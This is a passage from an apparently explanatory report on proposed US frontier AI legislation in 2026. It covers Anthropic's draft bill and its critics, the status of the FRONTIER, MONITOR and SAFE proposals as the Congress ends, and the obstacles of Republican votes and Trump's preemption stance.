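Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Lawmakers can learn more about what a company would accept from the wording of its bill than from its general support for regulation.

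### What happens when this Congress ends

Each proposal was at an early stage in December. H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had also been referred to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan released a summary of her revision on November 19 and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a second release carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer said his group was still seeking advice on the SAFE draft from experts and the relevant committees.

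Any bill that has not become law when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their proposals, and could change or combine them first. Democrats will control the next Congress, as Hashim and colleagues note, which should make committee hearings and votes easier to get.

Passing a law will still require Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan about the FRONTIER Act, but replacing state laws with a national rule was central to the bills they wrote together.

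Trump's position may be the larger obstacle. He has praised self-policing and asked Congress to preempt state laws, while the three proposals would regulate companies and let the states regulate them further. The sponsors could offer him limited preemption, such as a single incident report that satisfied both federal and state requirements. That would remove some duplicate paperwork without stopping a state from demanding stronger safeguards. A freeze like the one in the June draft would be a bigger concession, and many Democrats have rejected it.
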